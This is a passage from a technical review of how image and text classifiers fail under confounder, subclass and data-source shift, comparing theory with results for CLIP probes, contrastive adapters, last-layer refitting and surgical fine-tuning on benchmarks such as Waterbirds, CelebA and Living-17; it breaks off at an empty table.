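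Sagawa and colleagues ran a simulation with 3,000 examples, 90% of them matched. Even with extra weight on the mismatched groups, very large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, while the best small model had 28.5%. When the groups were equal in size, large models no longer did worse than small ones. They also predicted that discarding majority examples would help large models more than reweighting would, and it did on Waterbirds and CelebA.

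The effect of model size applies to training that gives extra weight to small groups. Under plain ERM, worst-group error on the two image datasets was high at every model size. The theorem also requires at least 2,000 matched examples for each mismatched one, whereas Waterbirds has 19. It proves that the mechanism can produce a worst-group error of two thirds, but does not predict the error on any benchmark.

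More recent work gives a similar account. Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance on a shortcut as the covariance between an input's true label and the model's output when the input's background is kept but its core part is replaced with an unrelated one. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that once a classifier uses the background to fit the majority examples, its loss on them flattens, and little gradient remains to teach it the core features.

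Li and colleagues therefore tried models that learn to generate the whole input for each class and then choose the class under which the input is most probable. Such a model has to learn more than the background. Trained from scratch, it reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 32.2% for ERM. This supports the explanation, although the two methods also used different network architectures. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

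Nagarajan and colleagues prove their results only for linear models and take the growth of the weights as an observation. Training can also fail when group sizes are not skewed. *Spawrious* (2023) reports that two types of spurious correlation in its benchmark still hurt generalization when the classes are perfectly balanced across groups.

Nagarajan and colleagues ran an experiment that is close to data-source shift. They tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, with no correlation between tint and label, and then tinted all the test pictures green. Accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more. They trace this to a correlation, which no person would notice, between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. A rare source can therefore be hard for a network even when the source label carries no information about the class.

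Subclass shift fits this theory poorly because it changes the core features, as in a shift from gibbons to gorillas. The easy tasks require those features to have the same distribution everywhere, though Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of cow types could differ in reality.

### Hidden subclasses

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) presents a theory explicitly about subclasses. In its model, a list of yes-or-no attributes is first drawn for each example. These attributes determine the distribution of a set of normally distributed hidden features, and a fixed function turns the features into the observed image. The label depends on only some of the attributes, and the others divide each class into unlabeled subclasses.

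Poor subclass accuracy can have two causes, inherent hardness and imbalance. Inherent hardness is the lowest worst-subclass error that any model of the chosen type can achieve, and it is high when a subclass resembles another class. Imbalance leads ERM to give rare subclasses little weight. Group DRO can correct for this if it has the subclass labels, but no training method can reduce the worst-subclass error below the inherent hardness.

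A two-dimensional example shows the effect of imbalance. Class $+1$ has a common subclass centred at $(4, 4)$ and a rare one at $(-4, 2)$, and class $-1$ is its mirror image, with centres at $(-4, -4)$ and $(4, -2)$. The rare subclasses make up a share $\alpha$ of each class. The second coordinate alone would separate the classes, but as $\alpha$ shrinks, a linear model trained with ERM and a penalty on large weights approaches classifying by the sign of the sum of the two coordinates. That sum is about $-2$ for the rare subclass of class $+1$, so the model gets nearly all of it wrong. Group DRO weights the coordinates by $-1$ and $4$, which gives both subclasses of class $+1$ a score of about 12. In the limit, worst-subclass accuracy goes to 1 for group DRO and to 0 for ERM.

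The theorem is stated for subclasses, but its mechanism is a confounder. The first coordinate has the same sign as the label in a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of examples, just as the background matches the bird in 95% of Waterbirds. Sohoni and colleagues use Waterbirds as their illustration, with the background as the unlabelled attribute. The result therefore does not apply to a balanced set of gibbons and gorillas. For that case, their theory leaves only inherent hardness as an explanation and does not predict its size.

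One part of their analysis does apply to all three kinds of shift. If two groups of a class have the same distribution in a model's feature space, the model must be equally accurate on both. If its accuracy differs by 10 points between two sources of the same class, and half the images come from each, then someone with access to the features could guess the source correctly at least 55% of the time. An accuracy gap between sources is therefore evidence that the sources differ in some way the network detects.

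Sohoni and colleagues also prove that a remedy does not strictly require subclass labels. If each subclass has a distinct Gaussian distribution in a known feature space, one can estimate these distributions and weight each example by its probability of belonging to each subclass. Minimizing the highest estimated subclass loss then comes within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best possible worst-subclass loss, where $n$ is the number of training examples. This is nearly the rate achievable with true labels. In practice the right feature space is unknown, so their clustering method approximates it with the features of a trained network.

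### Two other ways to classify shifts

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) describe each image by a set of attributes, one of which is the label. They assume that attributes always produce images by the same process, so a shift changes only how often each combination of attributes occurs. Spurious correlation changes the probability of the label given another attribute. Low-data drift makes some attribute values rare in training, and unseen data shift removes them entirely. In the unseen case, the authors require at least two other values of the attribute in training, because a model that has seen only one colour cannot learn that colour is irrelevant.

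Their test data contain every combination of attribute values equally often. This is possible for shape and colour, or for disease and hospital, but not for class and subclass. Living-17 has 17 classes and 68 subclasses, which would make 1,156 combinations, but only 68 of them exist because each subclass belongs to only one class.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, use two axes instead of a list. They compare the training distribution $p$ with the test distribution $q$ on the features $z$ that do not determine the label. Let $\mathcal{S}$ contain the feature values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and $\mathcal{T}$ those that occur in both. Diversity shift and correlation shift are then

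$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both run from 0 to 1. If the background is the only such feature in Waterbirds, and the test set keeps the training proportions of the two classes, diversity shift is 0 and correlation shift is about 0.35. For real datasets, Ye and colleagues estimate both by training a network to tell training images from test images and examining the features it uses. Their version of CelebA has mainly correlation shift. A change of data source can produce either kind of shift. Camelyon17, whose test images come from a new hospital, has mainly diversity shift, while ImageNet-V2, a later replication of ImageNet, has noticeable correlation shift even though people can hardly tell the two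 datasets apart.

Most of the entries below are derived from the definitions rather than measured. Those for seen sources assume that the sources are mixed unevenly in training and more evenly in the test set, and that each source makes up the same share of every class.

| Case | Yang and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounder (Waterbirds) | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | Spurious correlation | Correlation shift |
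| Subclasses, all seen and balanced | None | None | None |
| Subclasses, some unseen | Attribute generalization | Unseen data shift, loosely | Diversity shift |
| Sources, all seen | Attribute imbalance | Low-data drift | None |
| Sources, some unseen | Attribute generalization | Unseen data shift | Diversity shift |

None of these schemes covers the balanced version of Living-17, because they classify differences between training and test data, and its training and test data have the same mix of subclasses. Zhang and Ré compare groups with one another, so they can still call it a shift.

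Researchers still use both older classifications. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies combinations of the three shifts from Wiles and colleagues. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats diversity shift, one of the two axes of OoD-Bench, as a generalization of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. It describes correlation shift, the other axis, as a change in a hidden variable that influences both the label and some of the features.

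## Experiments on fixed embeddings from pretrained models

According to the theory, confounders are harmful because skewed group sizes in the training set encourage models to rely on a shortcut. Pretrained models allow a fairly direct check, because zero-shot classification doesn't use a benchmark's training set, while a probe or adapter on the same embeddings does. Comparing their scores shows how much training on the task helps or hurts.

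Zhang and Ré made this comparison with 11 pretrained models on the nine benchmarks. Seven are versions of CLIP, and two are versions of CLOOB, which also embeds images and text in one space. The other two are versions of GPT-Neo, a language model, used for the two text benchmarks. They trained the probes and adapters without group labels, but used group labels on the validation set to choose the settings and the wording of the zero-shot class descriptions.

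### Scores before and after ordinary training

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for CLIP ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and CLIP ViT-L/14 (a larger transformer). Zhang and Ré designed the contrastive adapter to improve on ordinary adapters.

| Model and classifier | Waterbirds (confounder) | CelebA (confounder) | Living-17 (subclass) | CIFAR-10.02 (data source) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
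| ResNet-50, zero-shot | 36.6 | 74.0 | 6.0 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-50, linear probe | 7.9 | 11.9 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| ResNet-50, adapter | 60.8 | 36.1 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive adapter | 83.7 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 25.7 | 62.1 | 4.0 | 72.0 |
| ViT-L/14, linear probe | 65.9 | 28.3 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| ViT-L/14, adapter | 78.4 | 36.7 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| ViT-L/14, contrastive adapter | 86.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 82.2 |

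Ordinary training helped in every case on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, but it sharply lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA. With the ResNet-50 probe, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 74.0% to 11.9%, while average accuracy rose from 81.9% to 94.7%. This fits the theory, since blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA's training set.

The order of difficulty depends on the classifier. For ResNet-50 with zero-shot classification, Living-17 is the hardest of the four benchmarks and CelebA the easiest, but with an ordinary adapter, CelebA is the hardest and Living-17 the easiest.

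Waterbirds fits the pattern less well. The ResNet-50 probe did worse than zero-shot classification, but the ResNet-50 adapter and both ViT-L/14 classifiers did better. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports linear probes for three more versions of CLIP, and all three improved on zero-shot, from 33.6% to 62.9%, from 47.0% to 56.8%, and from 34.0% to 66.5%. So the ResNet-50 probe, which fell to 7.9%, was the only one of the five probes to do worse than zero-shot. Its average accuracy of 93.5% is below the 95% that the background alone would give, so it may simply have been a poor fit.

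The other five benchmarks gave these worst-group accuracies, with CLIP ResNet-50 for the images and the larger GPT-Neo for the texts:

| Benchmark (shift, as filed) | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Adapter | Contrastive adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonliving-26 (subclass) | 6.0 | 32.0 | 61.3 | 55.3 |
| FMoW-WILDS (subclass) | 10.5 | 21.6 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| Amazon-WILDS (subclass) | 79.4 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
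| CIFAR-10.001 (data source) | 31.4 | 44.0 | 68.2 | 59.7 |
| CivilComments-WILDS (confounder) | 16.0 | 46.7 | 32.1 | 50.1 |

Training again helped on all the subclass and source benchmarks. It also seems to have helped on CivilComments, but this is weak evidence of an exception to the pattern for confounders, because the trained classifiers were so poor. Average accuracy there fell from 74.8% to 51.2% with the probe and 37.7% with the adapter, on a two-class task where Li and colleagues got 90.6% from ordinary training. One possible cause is that Zhang and Ré chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy, which can favour a classifier that is mediocre on every group.

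Zhang and Ré also classified each test picture by looking up the most similar training pictures. On ResNet-50 embeddings, this gave 39.9% on Waterbirds, 19.4% on CelebA, 64.0% on Living-17 and 51.5% on CIFAR-10.02. CelebA thus fell from 74.0% to 19.4% without any gradient descent, so the failure there does not depend on the training dynamics that Nagarajan and colleagues describe. The training set has 48 non-blond men for each blond man, and the embeddings place men near other men, which is enough to cause the failure.

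### How much depends on the zero-shot wording

Whether training helps or harms depends on the zero-shot score it is compared with, and zero-shot scores are unstable. Zhang and Ré give two for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, 36.6% in the main results and 49.8% in the appendix. They also report 49.8% for WiSE-FT, which averages a linear probe with the zero-shot classifier. One of the averages they tried gives the probe no weight, and they note that no average beat zero-shot classification on Waterbirds, so 49.8% is probably a genuine zero-shot score, perhaps from a different class description. Both scores lie between the probe's 7.9% and the adapter's 60.8%, so the probe harms and the adapter helps whichever one is used.

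(The preprint contains another slip. Its introduction gives CelebA as the dataset where ResNet-50 classifies only 6.0% of the worst group correctly, but in the results that figure belongs to Living-17, and CelebA has 74.0%. The published version by Zhang and Ré keeps the 6.0% in the introduction and drops the name of the dataset.)

Later papers differ by more. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, and Zhu and colleagues both tested the same two CLIP models zero-shot:

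| Zero-shot worst-group accuracy | Zhang and Ré | Ye and colleagues (*SAGE*) | Zhu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 36.6 or 49.8 | 41.0 | 54.2 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 74.0 | 75.2 | 55.0 |
| ResNet-50, Living-17 | 6.0 | not tested | 38.0 |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 25.7 | 27.6 | 26.5 |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 62.1 | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| ViT-L/14, Living-17 | 4.0 | not tested | 48.0 |

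Each team used the same public pretrained weights, so most of the difference presumably comes from how they described the classes. For ViT-L/14 on CelebA, the choice of starting score determines whether the linear probe appears to help or hurt. The probe's 28.3% is 34 points below the 2022 starting score but one point above Zhu and colleagues' score.

The finding for subclasses holds up better, because the Living-17 probes (53.3% and 84.0%) beat even the higher zero-shot scores. The wording of the descriptions still strongly affects how hard the benchmark looks. Living-17 takes its test pictures from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 per narrow class, so a worst-group accuracy of 6.0% means that the model classified three pictures of one subclass correctly. When Zhang and Ré added the group names to the descriptions, worst-group accuracy rose from 6.0% to 30.0% for ResNet-50 and from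 4.0% to 48.0% for ViT-L/14. On Nonliving-26, it rose from 6.0% to 56.0%. Much of the zero-shot difficulty under subclass shift therefore seems to come from the broad class names, whose embeddings match some subclasses poorly even though the pictures themselves are easy enough to classify. Group names helped ViT-L/14 much less on Waterbirds, where the score rose from 25.7% to 27.4%.

Training can also lower scores on confounder benchmarks where the zero-shot score is high. Zhu and colleagues used MetaShift, a set of cats photographed mostly indoors and dogs photographed mostly outdoors. Zero-shot classification scored 86.2% with ResNet-50 and 93.2% with ViT-L/14, while linear probes scored 75.4% and 84.6%. On Waterbirds, the zero-shot score of ViT-L/14 is only about 26%, and a probe improves on it even when trained on skewed data. The overall pattern is that ordinary training reliably helps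 under subclass and source shift, but can help or harm under confounder shift, and is most likely to harm a model that was already doing well.

### The distance between groups of one class

Zhang and Ré explained these results by the positions of the embeddings. If a class has high average zero-shot accuracy but one group with low accuracy, most of the class's image embeddings must be closest to the embedding of the correct description, while those of the low-accuracy group are closer to that of a wrong one. They reasoned that the low-accuracy group would also lie far from the other groups in its class.

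They measured this in two ways, by cosine similarity and by distance. For two groups $g$ and $g'$ of the same class, the average distance between their embeddings is

$$d(g, g') = \frac{1}{|g|\,|g'|} \sum_{u \in g} \sum_{u' \in g'} \lVert u - u' \rVert.$$

This quantity, called the alignment loss, comes from earlier work that trained the whole network. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues proved in *Correct-N-Contrast* that, for each class, the alignment loss limits the gap between worst-group loss and average loss. In outline, if moving an embedding by one unit changes the classifier's loss by at most $K$, then two groups at an average distance $d$ have mean losses that differ by at most $K d$, so groups that lie close together must have similar losses.

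Versions of CLIP with higher worst-group accuracy also had groups whose embeddings were closer together. Ordinary adapters sometimes failed to reduce this distance, notably on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy stayed low.

This is a correlation, and the bound works in only one direction. Close groups must have similar losses, but distant groups can both be classified correctly if each is on the right side of the boundary. For example, gibbons and gorillas can form separate clusters as long as no other animal's region lies between them. The ViT-L/14 linear probe is evidence of this, since it raised the Living-17 score from 4.0% zero-shot to 84.0% without moving any embeddings. Distance therefore explains zero-shot failures better than it explains what a trained classifier can achieve.

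### How the contrastive adapter works

An ordinary adapter minimizes the cross-entropy loss. Let $\hat{f}(u)$ be the adapted embedding of a picture, scaled to length one, $\hat{v}_c$ the embedding of the description of class $c$, and $\tau$ a constant called the temperature. For a picture of class $y$, the loss is

$$\ell(u, y) = -\log \frac{\exp(\hat{f}(u)^\top \hat{v}_y / \tau)}{\sum_{c} \exp(\hat{f}(u)^\top \hat{v}_c / \tau)}.$$

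The loss falls when a picture moves towards its own class description and away from the others. It compares each picture only with the class descriptions, of which Waterbirds has two, and not with other pictures.

The contrastive adapter adds such comparisons. It first needs a guess at which pictures belong to the badly classified group, and takes this from the pretrained model's own mistakes:

1. Predict the class of every training picture without using the labels, and mark the predictions as right or wrong.
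2. Take a wrongly predicted picture as the anchor, for example a gull in a forest that the model takes for a landbird.
3. Draw positives at random from the correctly predicted pictures of the same class. For the gull, these are mostly waterbirds on water.
4. Draw negatives from the pictures of other classes whose embeddings are nearest to the anchor. For the gull, these are likely to be landbirds in forests.

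Let $s(u, w) = \exp(\hat{f}(u)^\top \hat{f}(w)/\tau)$, which is large when the adapted embeddings of two pictures are similar. For an anchor $u$ with positives $p_1, \dots, p_P$ and negatives $m_1, \dots, m_M$, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{\text{con}}(u) = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \log\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} s(u, m_j)}{s(u, p_i)}\right).$$

Suppose the anchor is the gull in the forest, with a similarity of 0.5 to the positive, a gull on a lake, and 0.8 to the negative, a sparrow in a forest. At the temperature of 0.1 that Zhang and Ré used, the loss is about 3.05. If the adapter swaps the two similarities, the loss drops to about 0.05. The adapter can't use the background to make that swap, because the anchor shares it with the negative, so it has to give more weight to the bird.

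Each training step also applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss to a resampled set in which misclassified images of a class appear as often as correctly classified ones. This keeps the image embeddings close to the embeddings of the class descriptions. Without this loss, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 83.7% to 60.7% for CLIP with ResNet-50 and from 80.7% to 23.1% for another version of CLIP, with large differences between runs.

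For ResNet-50, the adapter has about 1% as many parameters as the pretrained network. It also worked with very little data: trained on only 100 Waterbirds images, one of which showed a waterbird on land, it had a worst-group accuracy 20.8 points above zero-shot.

The method's guesses about group membership need not be accurate. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhang and Ré made the first-step predictions by clustering the embeddings, because this gave better validation results than using the class descriptions. When Zhu and colleagues checked the method's guesses on Waterbirds, it had identified only 26 of the 56 training pictures in the worst group, waterbirds on land (46.4%). Only 15.6% of the pictures it flagged belonged to that group.

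### Why it wins on confounders and loses elsewhere

Contrastive adapters beat ordinary ones on Waterbirds and CelebA and lost to them on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, for both CLIP models. The published version by Zhang and Ré separates the two new ingredients, the contrastive loss and the "hard" sampling based on the model's mistakes. These are the worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50:

| Adapter | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
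| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 60.8 | 36.1 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| Hard sampling only | 56.3 | 84.5 | 58.7 | 58.5 |
| Contrastive loss only | 75.2 | 51.4 | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| Both | 83.7 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |

Sampling causes most of the drop on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02. On its own, it lowers performance by 12.0 and 10.3 points respectively, compared with 3.3 and 1.9 for the contrastive loss. Sampling also produces most of the gain on CelebA.

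Zhang and Ré suggest only that random sampling may be beneficial where ordinary training already works. A more specific explanation lies in the group sizes. Resampling offsets a real imbalance in CelebA, but Living-17 appears to have none, so showing misclassified images more often only distorts a good training mix. If a model gets 5% of a class wrong, resampling repeats each of those images about 19 times, and many of them may be odd or ambiguous rather than members of a neglected subclass.

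Zhang and Ré also tried deep feature reweighting with groups guessed from the model's mistakes, and the results support the same conclusion. Repeating the smaller guessed groups to make up for their rarity raised the ResNet-50 probe's score from 11.9% to 89.6% on CelebA, the confounder benchmark, but lowered it from 53.3% to 44.0% on Living-17 and from 51.3% to 38.5% on CIFAR-10.02. The groups in CIFAR-10.02 do differ in size, but its sources are so similar that the model's mistakes probably don't reveal which source a picture came from.

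The trade-off may not be inherent to robust training. Zhu and colleagues guess which examples belong to rare groups by removing the directions that correspond to the class names from each embedding, training a classifier on what remains, and selecting the examples it misclassifies. They then train a probe to predict class and guessed group together, correcting for group size, and add up the group weights within each class. With ViT-L/14, this method reached 87.2% on Waterbirds, 90.4% on CelebA and 85.0% on Living-17, where the ordinary probe reached 84.0%. With ResNet-50, it reached 65.0% on Living-17, which beats the ordinary probe but not the ordinary adapter from 2022.

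### Tests on newer models

CLIP dates from 2021, and later vision-language models have been trained on more and better data. Most tests of these later models cover only confounder shift. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is by far the largest, testing 194 public models zero-shot on CelebA and UrbanCars. The UrbanCars task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead a model.

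The best model, a version of Google's SigLIP, reached 89.2% on the worst group of CelebA and 86.4% on that of UrbanCars. Without any training on the task, it nearly matched the 2022 contrastive adapter's 90.0% on CelebA. Good zero-shot results are therefore possible under confounder shift, but larger models don't reliably produce them. In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 lower on CelebA and 4.2 lower on UrbanCars. One version of SigLIP 2 dropped from 82.4% to 34.4% on UrbanCars at the next size up.

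Training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of context, which helps when the context matches the car. Model size correlated at 0.52 with accuracy on images where both the background and the co-occurring object matched the car, but at only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. The overall trend was the same with 80 other prompt templates, although the wording changed individual scores considerably.

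Two smaller studies also test only confounder shift. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a method that does about equally well on Waterbirds when the training set has no birds on mismatched backgrounds, and gets similar results with CLIP and SigLIP 2 on pairs of vehicles. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) improves zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA by splitting embeddings into simpler parts. The gains are largest for models whose embedding space is curved.

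For subclass shift, Zhu and colleagues' 2025 results on Living-17 still use the original CLIP models. For source shift, the closest to a newer test is *SAGE*, by Ye and colleagues, which reports zero-shot results on VLCS, a benchmark that pools photographs from four older datasets. Worst-group accuracy on VLCS was 34.1% for both CLIP ResNet-50 and ALIGN, another image-and-text model, but only 4.1% for CLIP ViT-L/14, compared with 27.6% for that model on Waterbirds. Average accuracy on VLCS was between 72% and 79% for all three models.

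This result is a reason not to conclude from CIFAR-10.02, whose two sources are unusually alike, that source shift is the mild kind of shift. But it doesn't prove that the change of source causes the model to fail. Many VLCS photographs show several objects but carry one label, and a zero-shot classifier that predicts the wrong object in a street scene will fail wherever such scenes are common. Ye and colleagues trained nothing on VLCS, so their results also don't show whether a probe would recover the lost accuracy, as it did on CIFAR-10.02.

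## Experiments that train networks across many benchmarks

Zhang and Ré kept their pretrained models fixed. Training a whole network on a benchmark can also shift its features towards or away from a shortcut. Yang and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind, with 20 training methods on 12 datasets. Their image networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, except on Living-17, where they trained the network from scratch. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random settings, kept the one that did best on validation data, and repeated it with three random seeds.

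Their main results use no group labels, even for validation. Group DRO therefore minimizes the loss of the worst class instead of the worst group, deep feature reweighting (DFR) balances classes instead of groups, and they choose settings by worst-class accuracy. Three of the 20 methods cannot run without group labels. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of ERM with that of the best remaining method on ten of the datasets.

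| Dataset | Skew in training | ERM | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1 | 89.0 (DFR) |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 74.1 (class resampling) |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1 | 85.1 (last layer refitted with class weights) |
| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7 | 75.8 (DFR) |
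| CivilComments | Attribute and class imbalance | 63.2 | 68.6 (mild class weights) |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 66.8 (class resampling, tied) |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 68.7 (focal loss) |
| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalization | 76.8 | 78.2 (last layer refitted with class resampling) |
| NICO++ | Attribute generalization, attribute and class imbalance | 35.0 | 38.0 (DFR) |
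| Living-17 | Attribute generalization | 5.7 (average 27.7) | 9.3 (average 33.1; last layer refitted with class weights) |

CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are collections of chest X-rays, with groups defined by race and gender. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the groups depend on whether negation words appear. ImageNetBG has test pictures with exchanged backgrounds, and NICO++ lacks some combinations of object and setting in training. (The two datasets left out are medical ones for which the main results and the appendix disagree. For the hospital notes in MIMICNotes, ERM has 80.4% in one place and 24.2% in the other.)

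The Living-17 row uses the original version of the dataset, so it measures accuracy on unseen subclasses. The main results list 27.7% and 33.1% as worst-group accuracies, but the appendix lists them as average accuracies and gives worst-class accuracies of 5.7% and 9.3%. Random guessing among 17 classes would give 5.9%.

The gains are largest on datasets with a spurious correlation or class imbalance, and close to zero on the two with attribute imbalance alone. Yang and colleagues conclude that the field has made progress on spurious correlations and class imbalance but not on attribute imbalance or attribute generalization. If anything, the table overstates the newer methods' gains, because it shows the method with the best test score on each dataset. Gains of 0.1 and 0.4 points are well within the variation between runs.

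Some of the large gains came with losses on other metrics. On CheXpert, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 34 points, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.1%. Precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct, fell from 42.3% to 28.6% for the class with lower precision. A classifier that predicts the rare class more often will find more of its members but also produce more false positives.

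The Waterbirds result depends on the dataset's unusual validation set, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. DFR refits the last layer on this set, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, without requiring group labels. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this explanation. DFR scores 89.0% on Waterbirds with or without group labels for validation, but on CelebA it scores 86.3% with them and 73.7% without.

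The choice of when to stop training matters more for some datasets than for others. Yang and colleagues measured how far each rule for choosing when to stop fell short of the best possible choice. Using overall accuracy instead of worst-class accuracy increased the shortfall from 5.0 to 18.6 points on CelebA, from 0.8 to 7.2 on Waterbirds, and from 1.6 to 4.5 on Living-17, but only from 0.7 to 0.9 on ImageNetBG. Under confounder shift, a network can keep gaining overall accuracy while it gets worse on the smallest group, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop.

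### Balancing the features or the classifier

To see which part of a network benefits from balanced data, Yang and colleagues trained the feature extractor and the last layer separately. Each part received ordinary training, balanced sampling, or weights inversely proportional to group size, with classes standing in for the unknown groups. They then averaged the change in worst-group accuracy, relative to ERM, over the datasets dominated by each of their four basic shifts:

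| Dominant shift | Features balanced | Classifier balanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Yang and colleagues infer that ERM features are good enough only for some kinds of shift. The gain of 8.1 points suggests that under spurious correlation the features are mostly fine and the last layer uses them badly. The evidence that the features fall short under other shifts is weaker, because balancing the classes can do little when they are already nearly balanced, as they are in MultiNLI, MIMIC-CXR and all three datasets with attribute generalization. In Living-17 the classes are exactly equal in size, so every weight is the same, and ERM and three weighting methods have identical scores in every column of the appendix. A change of −0.4 points is about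 what one would expect from an intervention that barely changes the data, so it can't show whether the features are good enough for an unseen subclass.

MetaShift is a useful check because it has a spurious correlation but nearly balanced classes. DFR scored 81.4% there, slightly below ERM, and the best method gained only 3.0 points. ERM already does well on MetaShift, so there was less to gain. Still, part of the 8.1 points probably comes from the class imbalance in Waterbirds and CelebA, which is a separate problem from the spurious correlation.

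The average for attribute generalization also mixes different kinds of shift. In Zhang and Ré's terms, ImageNetBG is closer to a confounder benchmark, because the background changes while the object stays the same. Living-17 is the only one of the 12 datasets built from subclasses, and the two-hospital X-ray dataset is the only one built around a difference in source.

### Whether ordinary features are enough

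DFR is based on the idea that ordinary networks learn the core features well enough. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) went further in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, reporting that features from ERM are competitive with those from methods designed for group robustness.

For confounders, training a network to learn more robust features has made little difference once its last layer is refitted on group-balanced data. *ProME* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) trained networks on Waterbirds in four ways. Each variant divides the training images into two sets according to how well a model classifies them, and three of the four penalize a network that relies on different features in the two sets. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2%. After the last layer of every network was refitted on group-balanced validation data, the range narrowed to between 90.3%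 and 91.6%, with the variant without the penalty at 90.7%. On CivilComments, the same step reduced the spread from 10.0 points to 0.3.

The new last layer needs enough suitable data. With the features held fixed, Wang and colleagues got 73.8% on Waterbirds when they refitted the last layer on group-balanced training pictures, and 92.5% when they used validation pictures. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, and the features have already adapted to those pictures. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 training pictures, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%.

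Training groups don't seem to need exactly equal sizes. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled the core and spurious features as normally distributed and calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier for 117,649 different mixes of four groups. Accuracy averaged over the groups was 92.1% with balanced training data, and at least 91.8% with a tenth of the mixes. They also derived the direction of change in group sizes that raises accuracy fastest, which often differs from the direct route to balance. When they used an unbalanced mix chosen this way in four methods that retrain the last layer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA stayed about the same or improved.

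The name "ERM features" is slightly misleading, however, because much of what these features capture comes from pretraining. Yang and colleagues applied DFR to 11 starting networks on Waterbirds, again without group labels. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 77.4% for one of the CLIP models to 90.0% for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet without labels. Refitting the last layer can only use what is in the features, which depends heavily on the starting network.

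Wang et al. and Pan et al. use only groups defined by an attribute, so neither paper shows whether ordinary features are enough for subclasses or new data sources.

### Retraining one part of the network

One way to study the other kinds of shift is to give a trained network some labelled examples of the new data and see which layers need to change. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, did this for nine shifts. They first trained a network on a large source dataset. They then retrained only a chosen set of layers $S$ on a small target dataset and kept every other layer fixed:

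$$\min_{\theta_i,\; i \in S} \; \hat{L}_{\text{target}}\big(f(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of layer $i$ and $\hat{L}_{\text{target}}$ is the average loss on the target examples. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the target data had equal numbers from all four groups. For Living-17 and Entity-30, they came from the held-out subclasses.

The best choice of layers differed with the kind of shift. On Waterbirds and CelebA it was the last layer, and on Living-17 and Entity-30 a block in the middle. In each case, retraining the right part beat retraining the whole network. Two datasets from WILDS, on which Lee and colleagues used a CLIP transformer, gave these accuracies on the new data:

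| Retrained part | Camelyon17 (new hospital) | FMoW (new years and regions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
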